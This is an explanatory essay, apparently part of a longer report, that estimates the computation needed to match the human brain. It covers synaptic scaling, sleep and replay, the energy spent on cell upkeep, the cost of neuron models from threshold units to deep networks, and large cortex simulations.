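Many synapses grow stronger when the neurons on both sides fire together, which neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire the next time the sender does, which strengthens the synapse again. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the weight of one synapse, and each round of learning adds to the weight an amount proportional to that rate. If the first round adds 10%, every later round does too, and the weight is 2.6 times its starting value after 10 rounds and 117 times after 50. Weakening also reinforces itself, because a weakened synapse triggers fewer spikes and so has fewer chances to recover. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* cites a theoretical result by Miller and MacKay that circuits with purely Hebbian rules end up either unstable or silent.

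A neuron could stop this in several ways. It could have a fixed total weight to share among its synapses, so that one gains only at the expense of others, as *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes. After a busy period, it could also raise the amount of activity needed for strengthening. This second method, the sliding threshold, changes weights only at active synapses, according to *Mechanisms of Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity in vivo*, so it can't rescue a cell that has gone silent. A third mechanism, synaptic scaling, can rescue such a cell.

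### Synaptic scaling as a feedback loop

Gina Turrigiano and colleagues discovered synaptic scaling in 1998 in cultures of cortical neurons. They measured the currents that single vesicles produce, which correspond to q in the binomial model of release. When they blocked all spikes for two days with tetrodotoxin, these currents grew. When they blocked inhibition instead, the neurons at first fired much more, but over 48 hours the currents shrank and firing rates returned almost to normal.

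The loop needs a target firing rate, a sensor and a way to respond. Researchers first thought the sensor was calcium, which enters the cell with each spike. With less calcium coming in, the cell would add receptors at all its excitatory synapses, in proportion to their existing strength. This is now in doubt because in 2015, Fong and colleagues blocked the excitatory receptors in cultures but used light to keep the neurons spiking, and the synapses still scaled up. Excitatory synapses therefore seem to respond to lost input, whatever the firing rate. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024) reports that inhibitory synapses do follow spiking.

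*Electrostimulation to reduce synaptic scaling driven progression of Alzheimer's disease* models scaling with a factor c that multiplies all of a neuron's excitatory inputs. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in c = β × c × (target rate − actual rate)

where β sets the speed. (The full model adds a term that pushes harder the longer the gap lasts.) Suppose a neuron has a target of 5 spikes per second and loses half of its input, so its rate drops to 2.5. Suppose also that c changes every 12 hours, with β = 0.1. Three of its synapses start with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

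| Hours since the loss | Factor c | Spikes per second | The three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 1.3, 2.5, 5.0 |
| 24 | 1.48 | 3.7 | 1.5, 3.0, 5.9 |
| 48 | 1.81 | 4.5 | 1.8, 3.6, 7.2 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 5.0 | 2.0, 4.0, 8.0 |

Living animals show a similar recovery. In *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents*, Hengen, Lambo and colleagues (2013) closed one eye of young rats and tracked the firing rates of neurons in the visual cortex. The rates fell over the first two days, then returned to their set point within a few more days, although the eye stayed shut.

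The weights in the table keep their ratios of 1 to 2 to 4, so the neuron keeps what it learned by making some synapses stronger than others. Adding 1 to each weight would also raise the firing rate, but it would turn 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 3 and 5, which shrinks the relative differences. It is hard to confirm that real scaling is exactly multiplicative. Kim, Tsien and Alger (2012), in *An Improved Test for Detecting Multiplicative Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling*, showed that the usual test misleads because the smallest currents can't be distinguished from recording noise. Scaling up makes some of them large enough to detect, which distorts the comparison between the two sets of currents.

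Scaling also seems too slow to keep networks stable alone. Hebbian changes can take effect within minutes, while scaling takes hours or days. In 2017, Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli pointed out that models of learning networks stay stable only if something compensates for Hebbian changes within seconds or minutes, so brains probably have faster stabilizing mechanisms too, perhaps involving inhibition.

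Slow scaling would take a computer almost no work. Multiplying all 10,000 of a neuron's weights by c has the same effect as multiplying their sum by c, so the program needs only one extra number per neuron. Updating that number once a minute for 1e11 neurons, at five operations per update, takes about 8e9 FLOP/s. The standard estimate doesn't count this work, and if it did, removing it would not noticeably change the total.

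### Normalisation and weight decay

Engineers face a similar problem when they train artificial networks. If every layer of a 100-layer network makes its signals 10% larger, the signals end up nearly 14,000 times too large. Most language models therefore use layer normalisation or a variant of it, which rescales the activity of a whole layer to a standard size each time the layer runs. For a layer of 10,000 units with 10,000 inputs each, the rescaling takes about 50,000 operations, compared with 200 million for applying the weights.

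In 2021, Shen, Wang and Navlakha argued that normalisation methods and homeostasis in the brain are functionally equivalent, since both push units towards equal use. Their own training method, modelled on synaptic scaling, performed competitively with the standard ones. The main difference is speed, as normalisation corrects activity at once, while a neuron takes days.

Weight decay looks even more like scaling, since it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. At a typical setting of 0.99999, a weight that nothing reinforces loses 63% of its value over 100,000 steps. But weight decay has no target activity level, so it shrinks the weights of busy and quiet units alike, and only the training signal can restore them. An artificial network also has less need to limit weight growth, because its weights change to reduce an error and stop changing when the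 error is gone, whereas a Hebbian synapse keeps growing as long as its two neurons fire together.

### Sleep as a time for weakening synapses

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed that sleep exists largely to rebalance synapses. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, learning during the day mostly strengthens synapses, because neurons that fire rarely need stronger connections to signal a new coincidence to the rest of the brain. By evening, synapses are stronger overall, use more energy and have less room to grow, so they have to weaken. Tononi and Cirelli think this has to happen during sleep, because an awake brain mostly reactivates memories related to its surroundings, while the spontaneous activity of a sleeping brain can sample all of them.

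The most direct evidence comes from their own laboratory. *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues, 2017) compared mice that had slept for most of seven hours with mice that had stayed awake, either naturally at night or because new objects kept them up during the day. Each group had four mice. The researchers used electron microscopy to reconstruct 6,920 synapses from the motor and sensory cortex, and measured the area where axon and spine touch, which grows with synaptic strength. The people tracing the images did not know which group each mouse belonged to. The contact area was about 18% smaller after sleep than after either kind of waking, so time of day and stress don't explain the difference.

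The shrinkage was roughly proportional to size, as in synaptic scaling, but the largest 20% of synapses stayed the same on average. So did those without endosomes, the compartments that recycle a spine's membrane and receptors. This could protect established memories while weaker traces fade. Cirelli and Tononi (2020), in *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure*, also report smaller synapses after sleep in the hippocampus, and a larger decline in two-week-old pups.

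The method measures each synapse only once, in a dead animal, so the comparison is always between different mice. Size is also only an indirect measure of strength. Cary and Turrigiano (2021), in *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states*, measured strength more directly and found no change. They tracked sleep in young rats in real time and took brain slices right after about four hours that the animal had spent mostly asleep or mostly awake. Single-vesicle currents were the same in both cases, in the visual and the prefrontal cortex. In living rats, the visual cortex's response to input from the thalamus also stayed stable.

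The length of sleep might explain the conflict. The rats slept for 69% of the four hours before one set of recordings and 24% of the four hours before the other, a difference of about 1.8 hours. In the mice, the difference was at least three hours, so changes that build up slowly could have been too small to detect in the rats. Age doesn't explain the conflict, since the mice and rats were both about a month old.

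Researchers also disagree about when firing rates recover. Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016) used the closed-eye experiment again, this time following single neurons as the rats slept and woke. Rates recovered only while the rats were awake, and *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* adds that longer periods of waking brought larger gains. If homeostasis in general took place during sleep, rates should have recovered then. Later work from the same laboratory partly reconciles the two views. Torrado Pacheco and colleagues found that when neurons were firing too much, their rates came down during sleep and not during waking, and their synapses scaled down too. So sleep may weaken synapses that have become too strong, but do little after an uneventful day.

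A modelling study, *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle* (2025), shows how both results could be right. When average firing rates were the same in sleep and waking, sleep-like activity weakened synapses under some learning rules and strengthened them under others. Neuromodulators, whose levels differ between waking and the stages of sleep, might determine which rule applies.

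Even if Tononi and Cirelli are right, a computer would not need a night to scale down its weights. Multiplying 1e15 weights by a number just below one takes 1e15 FLOP, or one second on a computer that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. If it took ten operations to decide whether each synapse should shrink, the job would take ten seconds. The brain may need hours because it has no list of its synapses and has to find out which ones matter by running its circuits. A computer can store how much each weight matters and look it up, as Elastic Weight Consolidation does.

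### Replay as further training

The brain also repeats experience during sleep. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in an order that follows its path. During later sleep, some of these sequences recur roughly ten or more times faster, a phenomenon called replay. In 2009, Girardeau and colleagues used brief electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which most replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received pulses at other times. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* reports that keeping animals awake reduces replay, even though hippocampal neurons keep firing at high rates.

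Experiments with artificial networks show why replaying memories might justify spending a third of the day asleep. A network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a common test, a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time and then has to classify all ten. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) found that ordinary training scored about 20%, because the network remembered only the last pair. Elastic Weight Consolidation barely improved on this. Replaying examples of earlier digits, either stored or generated by a second network, scored around 90%, compared with 98% for a network that learned all the digits together.

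Replay doesn't always need stored examples. In 2022, Tadros and colleagues gave artificial neural networks a sleep-like phase with random input and a local Hebbian learning rule. Activity patterns from old tasks reappeared spontaneously, and the networks recovered part of what they had forgotten. This method is closer to what a sleeping brain could do, but it worked less well than replaying real examples.

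Large models can learn new data while replaying only a little of the old. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues continued training language models with up to 9 billion weights on new text. When about 5% of the training text came from the old data and the size of the updates followed a suitable schedule, the models matched ones retrained from scratch on all the data. Switching from English to German required a larger share of old data. If a brain needed only 5%, it could finish its replay in under an hour for each 16-hour day. The comparison is loose because the language models had already seen hundreds of billions of words and their new text resembled the old. A child meeting something entirely new may need much more repetition.

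If replay is training, its computation counts toward lifetime learning, not toward the FLOP/s needed to perform a task. The two can differ enormously. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train.

### What a system without sleep would save

Suppose sleep is pure upkeep and a computer can leave it out. An adult who sleeps eight hours is awake for 16 of every 24, so the saving is a factor of 24/16, or 1.5. Children sleep more, so if people average 10.5 hours a night until 18 and 8 hours after that, the factor over the first thirty years of life is about 1.7.

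Doing without sleep would save a computer time, but it wouldn't reduce the FLOP/s needed to match an awake brain. A computer matched to the brain would still need 1e15 FLOP/s to write a program in an hour, but it could work through the night. Forethought's estimate of 1e24 FLOP for lifetime learning includes sleep. Excluding sleep would lower the estimate to about 6e23, a small change compared with its uncertainty.

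Even 1.5 is probably too high for adults, because the sleeping brain is less active. According to *Homeostatic Changes in GABA and Glutamate Receptors on Excitatory Cortical Neurons*, the cortex uses up to 40% less energy in deep sleep than in waking. If synaptic events fell by 40% throughout the night, sleep would account for 23% of the day's events, and leaving it out would cut the total by a factor of 1.3. The saving is smaller still if some of the night's activity is replay that a learning system needs.

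### The energy that goes to upkeep

Brain cells also use energy for their own upkeep, whether the brain is asleep or awake. Engl and Attwell (2015), in *Non-signalling energy use in the brain*, estimate that this takes just under half of the brain's energy. Like Lennie's figure for the sodium pumps, their estimate comes from experiments that block the pumps. Other methods give lower estimates. Scientific American describes a study that assigned a third of the energy to upkeep, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work that implies about a fifth.

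It had been unclear which processes account for the brain's non-signalling energy use. Estimates for actin, a protein whose filaments give spines their shape and constantly grow at one end and dissolve at the other, ranged from under 1% of the brain's energy to half. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016, *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*) blocked one process at a time in slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Blocking actin turnover reduced oxygen use by 25%, and blocking the turnover of microtubules, the larger filaments inside cells, reduced it by 22%. Blocking the synthesis of lipids (the main component of membranes) and proteins together reduced it by 18%, but blocking protein synthesis alone made no detectable difference.

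These percentages are much too high for an awake adult brain. The slices had almost no electrical activity and used about 0.47 millimoles of oxygen per litre of tissue per minute, compared with about 1.8 in an anaesthetised rat and an estimated 6 in the grey matter of an awake one. The blocked processes used about 0.3 in total. At the same rate, they would make up 17% of the anaesthetised rat's oxygen use and 5% of the awake rat's. Engl and colleagues also expect them to slow with age, as growth ends. So a large part of the upkeep energy remains unexplained. Vesicles waiting at synapses may account for some of it. Live Science's *We finally know why the brain uses so much energy* reports that they seem to leak energy constantly, even when the synapse is silent.

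Subtracting this share from the brain's FLOP/s would be a mistake, because the standard estimate never counted this work, just as it never counted the work of the ion pumps. If a neuron's lipids and filaments lasted longer, the number of synaptic events would stay the same. Some of the upkeep may also serve learning, since a spine needs its actin to change size. The operations for that belong in the allowance for learning, however much energy the actin uses.

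Upkeep's share of the energy affects the estimate indirectly, by limiting the firing rate. If upkeep took only a third of the cortex's energy and the sodium pumps got the rest, Lennie's method would give about 0.4 spikes per second instead of 0.16, which would raise the estimate.

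## Why simulating a neuron costs more than doing its job

A detailed enough simulation of a neuron would include the upkeep that the standard estimate leaves out. Published estimates for the whole brain range from about 1e13 to 1e43 FLOP/s, mostly because of different choices about how much of the cell to track.

### Models of a neuron, from simple to detailed

The simplest neuron model in common use is the unit in artificial neural networks. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't (a ReLU). The output stands for an average firing rate, so the model has no spikes. Carlsmith allows one FLOP per update, not counting the additions, and assumes one update every 10 milliseconds.

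An integrate-and-fire model tracks one membrane potential and produces spikes. Given a steady input, the basic version spikes at perfectly regular intervals, whereas many real neurons fire quickly at first and then slow down.

Eugene Izhikevich's model of 2003 reproduces this slowing by adding one variable:

change in v per millisecond = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

change in u per millisecond = a × (b × v − u)

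Here v is the membrane potential in millivolts, I is the input, and u pulls the potential back down. When v reaches 30, the neuron has spiked, so v drops to c and u rises by d, which delays the next spike. Different values of a, b, c and d produce different styles of firing. The calculation takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond.

Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model is based on measurements of the squid giant axon. It calculates what fraction of the membrane's sodium and potassium channels is open at each moment, and how much current flows through them. Channels open and close fast, so the calculation runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each step takes about 120 FLOPs, or 1,200 per millisecond, nearly 100 times as many as Izhikevich's model needs. Izhikevich argues that a change of variables turns a large class of such models into his. If so, most of the extra arithmetic has little effect on the output.

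A multi-compartment model divides the dendrites and cell body into segments. Each segment has its own potential and channels and exchanges current with its neighbours. If each of 300 segments takes as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulating one neuron takes 360,000 FLOPs per millisecond. Molecular models also simulate the proteins and chemical reactions inside the cell.

| Model | What it tracks | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
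|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit (ReLU) | Average firing rate | 0.1 | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | One membrane potential | 5 to 13 | 5e14 to 1.3e15 |
| Izhikevich | Potential and one recovery variable | 13 | About 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Potential and ion channels | 1,200 | About 1e17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed neuron model | Spikes and potential | 1e7 | About 1e21 |
| Detailed multi-compartment model | Potentials and channels throughout the dendrites | 1e10? | 1e24? |
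| Molecular simulation (Henry Markram's estimate) | Molecules | | 4e29 |

The question marks are Carlsmith's. He got 1e24 by multiplying the deep network's figure by 1,000, because that network had run about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model it imitated.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 1e15 to 1e43 FLOP/s, depending on how much detail is simulated. They give 1e18 for a spiking network, 1e25 for the cell's metabolism and 1e27 for the states of its protein complexes. Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Carlsmith points out that 1e18 doesn't fit their own method, since 1e15 synapses at 10 FLOPs per millisecond each would take 1e19 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most attendees placed the necessary detail between the spiking network and the metabolism, a range of seven orders of magnitude. The attendees may not be typical of neuroscientists.

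The amount of computation a model needs also depends on which behaviour the modeller wants to reproduce accurately. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that standard numerical methods correctly reproduce synchronisation in large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons only if the time steps are very small. Steps of 0.001 milliseconds would increase the computation needed for the same simple neurons a thousandfold, to around 1e18 FLOP/s.

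### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has 26 billion synapses and about 9 million neurons in 86 regions, with hundreds of compartments per neuron. According to GeekWire (2025), Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

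Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.3e15 FLOP/s on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. If it held that speed for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second of brain activity, it used about 2.3e17 FLOP, or 2.6e7 per neuron per simulated millisecond. At that rate, simulating 1e11 neurons in real time would need about 2.6e21 FLOP/s, a few hundred times less than Carlsmith's tentative 1e24. Mouse neurons are smaller than human ones, which may explain part of the gap.

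The speed is also less than 2% of Fugaku's peak of 4.4e17 FLOP/s. Moving data often limits large simulations more than arithmetic does, and Feng and colleagues say that memory is the main limit on spike delivery in their simulator. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, an earlier simulation on Japan's K computer, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, took 41 minutes per simulated second.

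Feng and colleagues gave up detail for scale, simulating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses at 2.4e16 FLOP/s on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. To save memory, the program discards each synapse after use and regenerates it from a random seed when the next spike arrives. This works only because the weights are random and never change, so the network has not learned anything.

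The mouse simulation can't learn either, and Arkhipov told GeekWire that it also lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He warned that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong. Both runs are evidence of how much computation a simulation needs, but neither performs a task, so they aren't evidence of how much a task needs.

### Adding two numbers the hard way

A computer can add two 32-bit whole numbers with one instruction. Inside the chip, the circuit for this can be a chain of 32 one-bit adders with 28 transistors each, or 896 in total. A program could get the same answer by simulating the circuit. Each one-bit adder has five logic gates, so simulating the gates takes 160 operations per sum. Simulating the voltages requires updating every transistor in tiny time steps. With 1,000 steps per sum and 10 FLOPs per transistor per step, one sum takes about 9 million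 FLOPs.

Christiano turns this into a rule in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. When applied to a computer chip, any method of counting a brain's FLOPs should give one FLOP for each FLOP the chip performs. A V100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. Counting the arithmetic needed to simulate its transistors would give at least 1e21 FLOP/s, even if each FLOP used only an adder as small as the one above. The totals for detailed neuron models count simulation arithmetic in the same way.

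Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a real example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs of the 1990s could imitate it well enough to play its games at 25 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. Another program simulates every transistor in very old games, and in 2011 the fastest PC couldn't run even *Pong* that way in real time.

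The fast imitations often needed patches for particular games, which people could write because they could see when a game went wrong. Nobody can do this for most brain circuits, because nobody knows what those circuits are supposed to do. Complete access to the hardware isn't enough to find out. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s whose every transistor they could observe and manipulate. The methods found patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

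Engineers design adders so that small differences between transistors can't change the sum, but neurons didn't evolve under that constraint. De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity rather than simplifying. Two other experts drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the earliest neurons probably did something very simple, that human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals, and that evolution tends to recombine parts that already work. Carlsmith did not investigate this argument further.

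### Why the job might be cheap

Carlsmith's method leaves out any detail inside a cell that doesn't change the signals it sends to other cells. This excludes a lot of chemistry, but it doesn't show that the signals are easy to calculate. Besides spiking, neurons signal by releasing gases such as nitric oxide, passing current directly to their neighbours and creating weak electric fields. Christiano expects these routes to carry less information than axons, because it would be strange for the brain to devote so much of its energy and volume to axons if it had a better channel.

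Several experts argued that a neuron's job must be simple because so little information goes in and out. If each of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives one spike per second, timed to the millisecond, the neuron takes in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out about 10. But Christiano notes that a few bits can encode a very hard problem, such as whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long logical formula, and the answer is a single bit. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number that is the product of two primes. It is about 800 bits long, which a neuron with 1,000 synapses takes in in less than a tenth of a second, but finding the primes took about 900 years of processor time, or roughly 6e19 clock cycles.

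We could judge how much computation a neuron's job requires by counting bits only if there were very few of them. A lookup table with about a million entries can replace any calculation on 20 bits, but a table for 800 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Neurons don't seem to do hard computations such as factoring large numbers, and any hidden computation would also need energy. Christiano would bet that biology needs at least 10 molecules of ATP to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most 1e20 ATP per second, so if Christiano is right, the brain can do at most about 1e19 FLOP/s. Christiano leaves a margin and says he is very confident that 1e20 FLOP/s is enough. If so, the totals of 1e21 FLOP/s and above overstate the compute needed to do the brain's job. Both limits depend on his judgement of how efficient biological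 machinery is, because physics in principle allows computation that uses almost no energy.

Noise limits the useful detail too. Koch estimated in 1999 that a neuron's membrane potential has no more than about 100 distinguishable levels above its noise, or 6 to 7 bits, so calculating it more precisely gains nothing in that one cell. But an effect too small to notice in one neuron can matter across many. Suppose a process raises the potential of 10,000 neurons by 0.1 millivolts, and each has independent noise of 1 millivolt. The noise in their average is only 0.01 millivolts, so the shift is ten times as large as the noise. A constant shift is easy to include as a fixed correction, but one that depends on the input in a complicated way may not be. The noise in each quantity also doesn't determine how many quantities a model needs. Carlsmith did not try to calculate a numerical limit from noise.

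Noise rules out requiring a simulation to match every spike of the brain it copies. When Izhikevich and Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulation, the network's firing reorganised completely within half a second. Even a molecular simulation would soon stop matching the brain's spikes. A looser standard has risks too. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that a model can do well on the usual statistical measures and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

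Slow processes need few updates. Suppose each neuron has 100,000 chemical quantities that change over hours, and a program updates each one once a minute with 10 operations. That takes about 17,000 FLOP/s per neuron, close to the 13,000 for Izhikevich's model. Fast events often drive slow ones, so the program may also have to keep a running total of spikes at each synapse. At Lennie's firing rate, one addition per spike at each of 1e15 synapses takes 1.6e14 FLOP/s. But ion channels and the electrical activity of dendrites change within milliseconds, so a program that models them can't save computation this way.

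Even for fast processes, a program may not have to calculate every time step separately. Christiano suggests adding up a neuron's inputs over a longer period, then computing all its spikes at once. The program can't wait longer than a spike takes to travel, because a neuron's spikes can return through other cells and change its own input. Feng and colleagues already use such delays to group messages between processors. In their model, a spike takes 76 time steps on average to arrive, though the shortest delay is one step. Sarpeshkar's estimate seems to go further, counting only one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model per spike. At one spike per second, this takes about 1.2e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of the compute needed to run the model continuously.

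### A low bet and a worst-case budget

Byrnes thinks that 1e14 FLOP/s is a "very conservative upper bound" on what human-level AI needs. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15 and 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and he allows one FLOP per synaptic event, which gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s. He would divide this by perhaps another 100, a factor he gives "without justification", because running the brain's algorithms directly should take far less work than simulating neurons that run them.

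His bound depends on the adder argument even before he applies that factor. Updating 1e11 integrate-and-fire neurons every millisecond takes 5 to 13 times as much computation as his total of 1e14, so that total is enough only if a program can skip most of those updates. His biggest doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation and use more hardware to make up for it. In 2024 he raised his estimate of the information an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of a man who had reportedly memorised thousands of books, but he kept his overall conclusion.

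Stephen Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. He told Carlsmith that nobody knows yet how much simplification is possible, so people should plan around the most conservative estimates. He also warned that simple models may have succeeded only on the circuits that are easy to model. His advice suits someone buying a computer to emulate a brain, since the project would fail if the machine were too small. It is less useful for estimating how much computing power is required, because there is always a more detailed model that needs more.

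Carlsmith distinguishes how neuroscientists should do their research from what someone should bet now that they will find. He bets that running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, at 1e17 FLOP/s, would already use more compute than the brain's tasks require. This is compatible with Byrnes's figure but doesn't confirm it.

So far, neither side can prove much from the worm. Larson said that no model yet captures even half of its nervous system's behaviour. Hodgkin-Huxley models of all 302 neurons would need only about 4e8 FLOP/s, which a phone can supply, so computing power isn't the obstacle. Larson suggests that if OpenWorm succeeds, researchers could use its model to set a limit on how much complexity a nervous system needs, then simplify the model step by step.

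## What dendrites compute and what it costs to match

Carlsmith's view that 1e17 FLOP/s is probably more than enough rests on models that treat each neuron as a single point with one voltage. A real cortical neuron has thousands of synapses spread across a branching tree of dendrites, and the branches can transform signals before they reach the cell body. If each neuron computes as much as a small network, an estimate should include a small network for every neuron, and estimates that do this have reached 1e21 FLOP/s.

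### How a branch combines its inputs

At its simplest, a dendrite is a leaky cable. An active synapse raises the voltage nearby, and the rise shrinks as it spreads towards the cell body, so a synapse at the tip of a branch has less effect than one near the body. A point model can allow for this by giving the distant synapse a smaller weight.

In a passive dendrite, neighbouring excitatory synapses also weaken one another slightly, so clustered inputs have a little less effect than scattered ones. The current through an excitatory synapse depends on how far the local voltage is from about 0 millivolts. If the dendrite rests at −70 millivolts and one synapse brings it to −60, a second synapse at the same spot lets in 14% less current.

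NMDA receptors, a type of channel at most excitatory synapses, reverse this. Magnesium ions block these channels when the dendrite is near its resting voltage and leave when the voltage rises. One active synapse can't do much to unblock its own channels. But if enough neighbouring synapses are active within a few tens of milliseconds, their combined voltage unblocks channels at all of them, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more. This produces an NMDA spike, a large rise in voltage that lasts tens of milliseconds and stays mostly within the branch. The same number of active synapses scattered over many branches wouldn't trigger one.

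Polsky, Mel and Schiller tested this in 2004 by stimulating pairs of spots on dendrites in slices of rat cortex. When two inputs on the same branch were strong enough, their combined effect was much larger than the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of inputs on different branches just added up.

The large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex have a second mechanism, the calcium spike. It can start near the top of a long dendrite that each cell extends towards the surface of the brain. The spike occurs most easily when input arrives there just as the cell body fires, because the body's spike travels back up the dendrite. The calcium spike makes the cell fire a burst, so a burst can signal that two streams of input coincided.

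### A neuron as a two-layer network

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel put the idea of separate branches into a formula in 2003. They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus in detail, activated dozens of its synapses in different arrangements, and found that they could predict its firing rate with

firing rate = g(α₁s(n₁) + α₂s(n₂) + … + αₖs(nₖ))

Here nⱼ is the weighted sum of the inputs to branch j, s is an S-shaped function that represents the branch's threshold, αⱼ is the branch's influence on the cell body, and g turns the total into a firing rate. The simulated cell had several dozen such branches. If s were a straight line, the formula would reduce to g applied to one weighted sum, which a point neuron can also compute.

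Suppose a cell should fire for things that are red and round or yellow and long, but not for things that are red and long or yellow and round. One threshold unit can't do this. The weights for red and round must add up to at least the threshold, and so must those for yellow and long, so all four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the weights for red and long must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those for yellow and round, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold.

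A cell with two branches can do it if one branch receives red and round and the other receives yellow and long. Each active input contributes 1, and a branch with n active inputs outputs s(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−5(n − 1.5))), which is close to 0 for one input and close to 1 for two.

| Active inputs | First branch | Second branch | Total | Fires if the threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 | Yes |
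| Yellow, long | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Red, long | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 | No |
| Yellow, round | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 | No |

Responding to a light or a sound but not to both is harder, because a branch that responds more strongly to more input can't do it alone. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues found a mechanism that could, in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Dendrites of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 produced calcium spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank when it was stronger. If the light and the sound are each just strong enough to trigger a spike, both together produce a weaker response than either alone. The researchers showed in a model that one neuron could solve this "exclusive or" problem, but they did not show that neurons in a living person use the mechanism this way.

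### A deep network that imitates one cell

Two layers may be too few to describe everything a cell does from one millisecond to the next. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured a cell's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They used a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They fed it random spikes at synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the output spikes. They then trained networks to predict both from the same input.

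The spike predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Simulated cell | Smallest network that gave a good fit | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
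| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels each | 0.9911 |

The seven-layer network also accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. It was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment to a window of recent input. None of the ordinary fully connected networks tried in a wide search fitted well. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the necessary depth at five to eight layers.

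NMDA receptors therefore account for most of the complexity. Calcium spikes seem to matter less in this model. Without NMDA receptors, the network learned weights close to zero for synapses at the top of the cell, although calcium spikes still sometimes occurred there. Matching a single branch with nine NMDA synapses took only four hidden units, one of which responded to synapses activated in order from the tip towards the cell body.

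An AUC of 0.991 is less impressive than it looks, because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once per second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A network with false alarms in 0.2% of those silent milliseconds would predict about two false spikes for every real one, though some of the false alarms might be real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late.

ELSC, the researchers' institute, estimates in *In the Spotlight* that matching one cortical neuron takes about 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Five to seven layers of 128 channels each give nearly the same range, 640 to 896. The institute leaves open which of the neuron's abilities the brain actually uses.

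### From one cell to 1e21 FLOP/s

The seven-layer network has about 10 million weights and uses each once per simulated millisecond, which takes roughly 1e7 FLOPs per millisecond, or 1e10 FLOP/s. Giving each of the brain's roughly 1e11 neurons such a network would therefore take about 1e21 FLOP/s.

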